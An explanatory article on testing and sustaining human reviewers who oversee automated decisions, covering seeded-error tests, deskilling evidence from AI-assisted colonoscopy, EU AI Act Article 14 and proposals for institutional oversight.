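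Threat image projection tests only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had taken mock weapons or explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the scanning and searching of passengers, so the checkpoints could have failed even if screeners scored well on projected images. An office can run an equivalent test by following some seeded errors past the reviewer's screen to see whether the correction reaches the payment system before the money goes out.

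### How many errors a test needs

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many seeded errors.

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Cases needed to find as many natural errors at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | about 1,000 |
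| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | about 5,000 |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | about 20,000 |

The main argument for seeding errors is that an expert who needs ten minutes to establish each right answer would take more than 800 hours to go through 5,000 cases. The false-override rate takes much less work to measure, because only cases that the reviewer changed can be false overrides. An office can therefore use seeded errors to measure the catch rate, check reviewers' changes to real cases to measure the false-override rate, and audit a small random sample of approved cases to look for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

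Small tests are poor at detecting decline. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 errors in spring and 33 of 50 in autumn, the fall from 80% to 66% could be due to chance, so the office should repeat the test before it blames anyone. Individual scores are even less reliable. If ten reviewers see five seeded errors each, the true catch rate of one who catches three could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%. Hofer and Schwaninger, who studied threat image projection in 2005, recommended combining a lot of data before judging a screener and using a large library of pictures that resemble the real threats.

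### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

A reviewer who no longer does the task may gradually get worse at judging it, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval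 1.6 to 10.5).

This result from real patients is worrying, but the study was observational and something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those done with the software on, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different patients. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

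Other results from the study make it harder to attribute the whole fall to loss of skill. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that loss of skill may have made the software look useful in earlier trials by lowering doctors' results without it. But a change in the patients would also lower detection both with and without the software. The fall was largest at the centres that had done best beforehand, as we would expect if their earlier figures had been unusually good by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

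A Norwegian trial with a better design found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

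| | Before | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors' last period came about 17 months after their first on average, so improvement through practice could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also left out smaller polyps, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas. The trial is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the Polish result.

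*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that the Polish study was the only direct evidence of skill loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also covers a prospective trial that found no such effect, and it calls the evidence inconsistent. In a reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers described it as a way to generate hypotheses. Lasting skill loss among reviewers is therefore a reasonable concern, but nobody has established how common or how large it is.

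### Unaided practice, rotation and periodic tests

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduling work with the software off and auditing performance separately with and without it.

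Unaided practice is sensible, and ten minutes of manual work improved people's monitoring in Parasuraman's flight simulation. But the Polish doctors were already doing a lot of unaided work. The software was on or off depending on the date, and after it arrived they did 47% of their examinations without it. Either they lost skill despite working unaided almost half the time, or they lost none and the study gives no reason to introduce unaided practice. An office that tries it should tell people soon afterwards what they missed.

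Rotation means moving people between reviewing and doing the task. A claims officer might decide claims from scratch for one week in four. This keeps up their knowledge of the work and breaks up long periods of watching. European aviation rules already limit such periods, normally allowing screeners no more than 20 minutes of continuous image viewing. Rotation has a bigger downside in a small team, where the person moved away may be the only one who knows the system's weaknesses.

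Periodic tests show whether either measure is needed. Twice a year, reviewers could decide 50 old cases with known answers without the system's help. If their scores don't fall, there is little reason to add more practice. The test should include the kinds of difficult cases the organisation relies on them to handle, because a reviewer can stay good at routine claims while forgetting how to handle a rare one.

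### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many uses in hiring, education, credit and public benefits count as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

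Article 14 also requires developers to enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first European law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one. They also point out that the duty falls on the developer, but the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as how many cases each person reviews and how long they have. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

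Adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual would achieve almost nothing, because general warnings have little effect. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that a developer should therefore have to show that its measures work. They consider this hard to enforce. A single mistaken approval can't prove automation bias, since a careful person might have made the same mistake. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention.

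Some systems fall outside Article 14 because their developers may judge for themselves that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to influence a human assessment without proper review. Automation bias could make that judgement wrong. Complying with Article 14 also doesn't guarantee compliance with data-protection law. In the SCHUFA case, about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a decision can count as automated even when a person formally makes it, if it rests decisively on the score.

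The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations could use the extra time to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch, since a year of that data would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

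### Who should have to prove that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame from the agency to the reviewer. Green proposed a stricter rule, under which an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on either. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

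Green calls this institutional oversight. The main decision comes before the system is in use, when an agency can still choose not to buy it, and oversight is the job of people who can see the whole system. A reviewer looking at one file can't tell whether the program refuses twice as many claims in one district as in another. Laux made a related proposal in a 2024 article, to keep the individual reviewers but design the institution on the assumption that they will sometimes fail.

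Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County departed from faulty scores, and some bail judges did better than the algorithm they overrode. But these cases support his rule about evidence, because nobody could have known which reviewers would succeed without measuring their performance.

A more practical objection is cost. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require it everywhere. They would prefer technical standards that refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist. A checklist is cheaper, but an office could tick every item and still catch only 20% of errors. Varying the test with the stakes would be more reasonable. A town council that uses a program to sort parking complaints could test its reviewers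 with 50 seeded errors, while a ministry that uses one to refuse benefits should have to run the full comparison. Neither can get evidence from its own staff until they have used the system, so the rule would have to allow a limited trial.

Institutional oversight can also be a formality. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. A committee that reviews an agency's evidence needs the authority to refuse, just as a benefits officer does.

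### Warning signs

Between tests, ordinary records can contain signs that a review is failing. None of those below is proof, but each is a reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve cases faster than anyone could read them | Too many cases, or targets that reward speed | Time a proper check and reduce the caseload to fit |
| The override rate drops although the system hasn't changed | Less checking, or easier cases | Run seeded errors and audit approved cases |
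| Reviewers catch seeded errors, but appeals reveal others they missed | Seeds that are too easy or recognisable | Plant errors like the missed ones |
| A second reviewer almost never disagrees with the first | Each relies on the other | Have them decide separately, and name who is responsible |
| Scores on unaided tests fall | Too little practice or feedback | Schedule unaided work and give the answers soon afterwards |
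| Reviewers report errors, but the outputs take effect anyway | No real authority | Let reviewers stop the output themselves |
| Reviewers spoil as many cases as they repair | Nothing to add, or too much suspicion | Limit review to cases where they have extra information |

Reviewers' complaints can be useful evidence too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know exactly what their job was and where the AI tended to go wrong. The workshops didn't measure whether this information would help reviewers catch more errors. Still, a manager who hears the same complaints should compare the caseload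 with the time available before ordering more training.

If reviewers mostly follow the system's recommendations, the organisation should decide whether it would accept the system's error rate without any review. If it would not, it should suspend the system until a new test shows that the review has improved.
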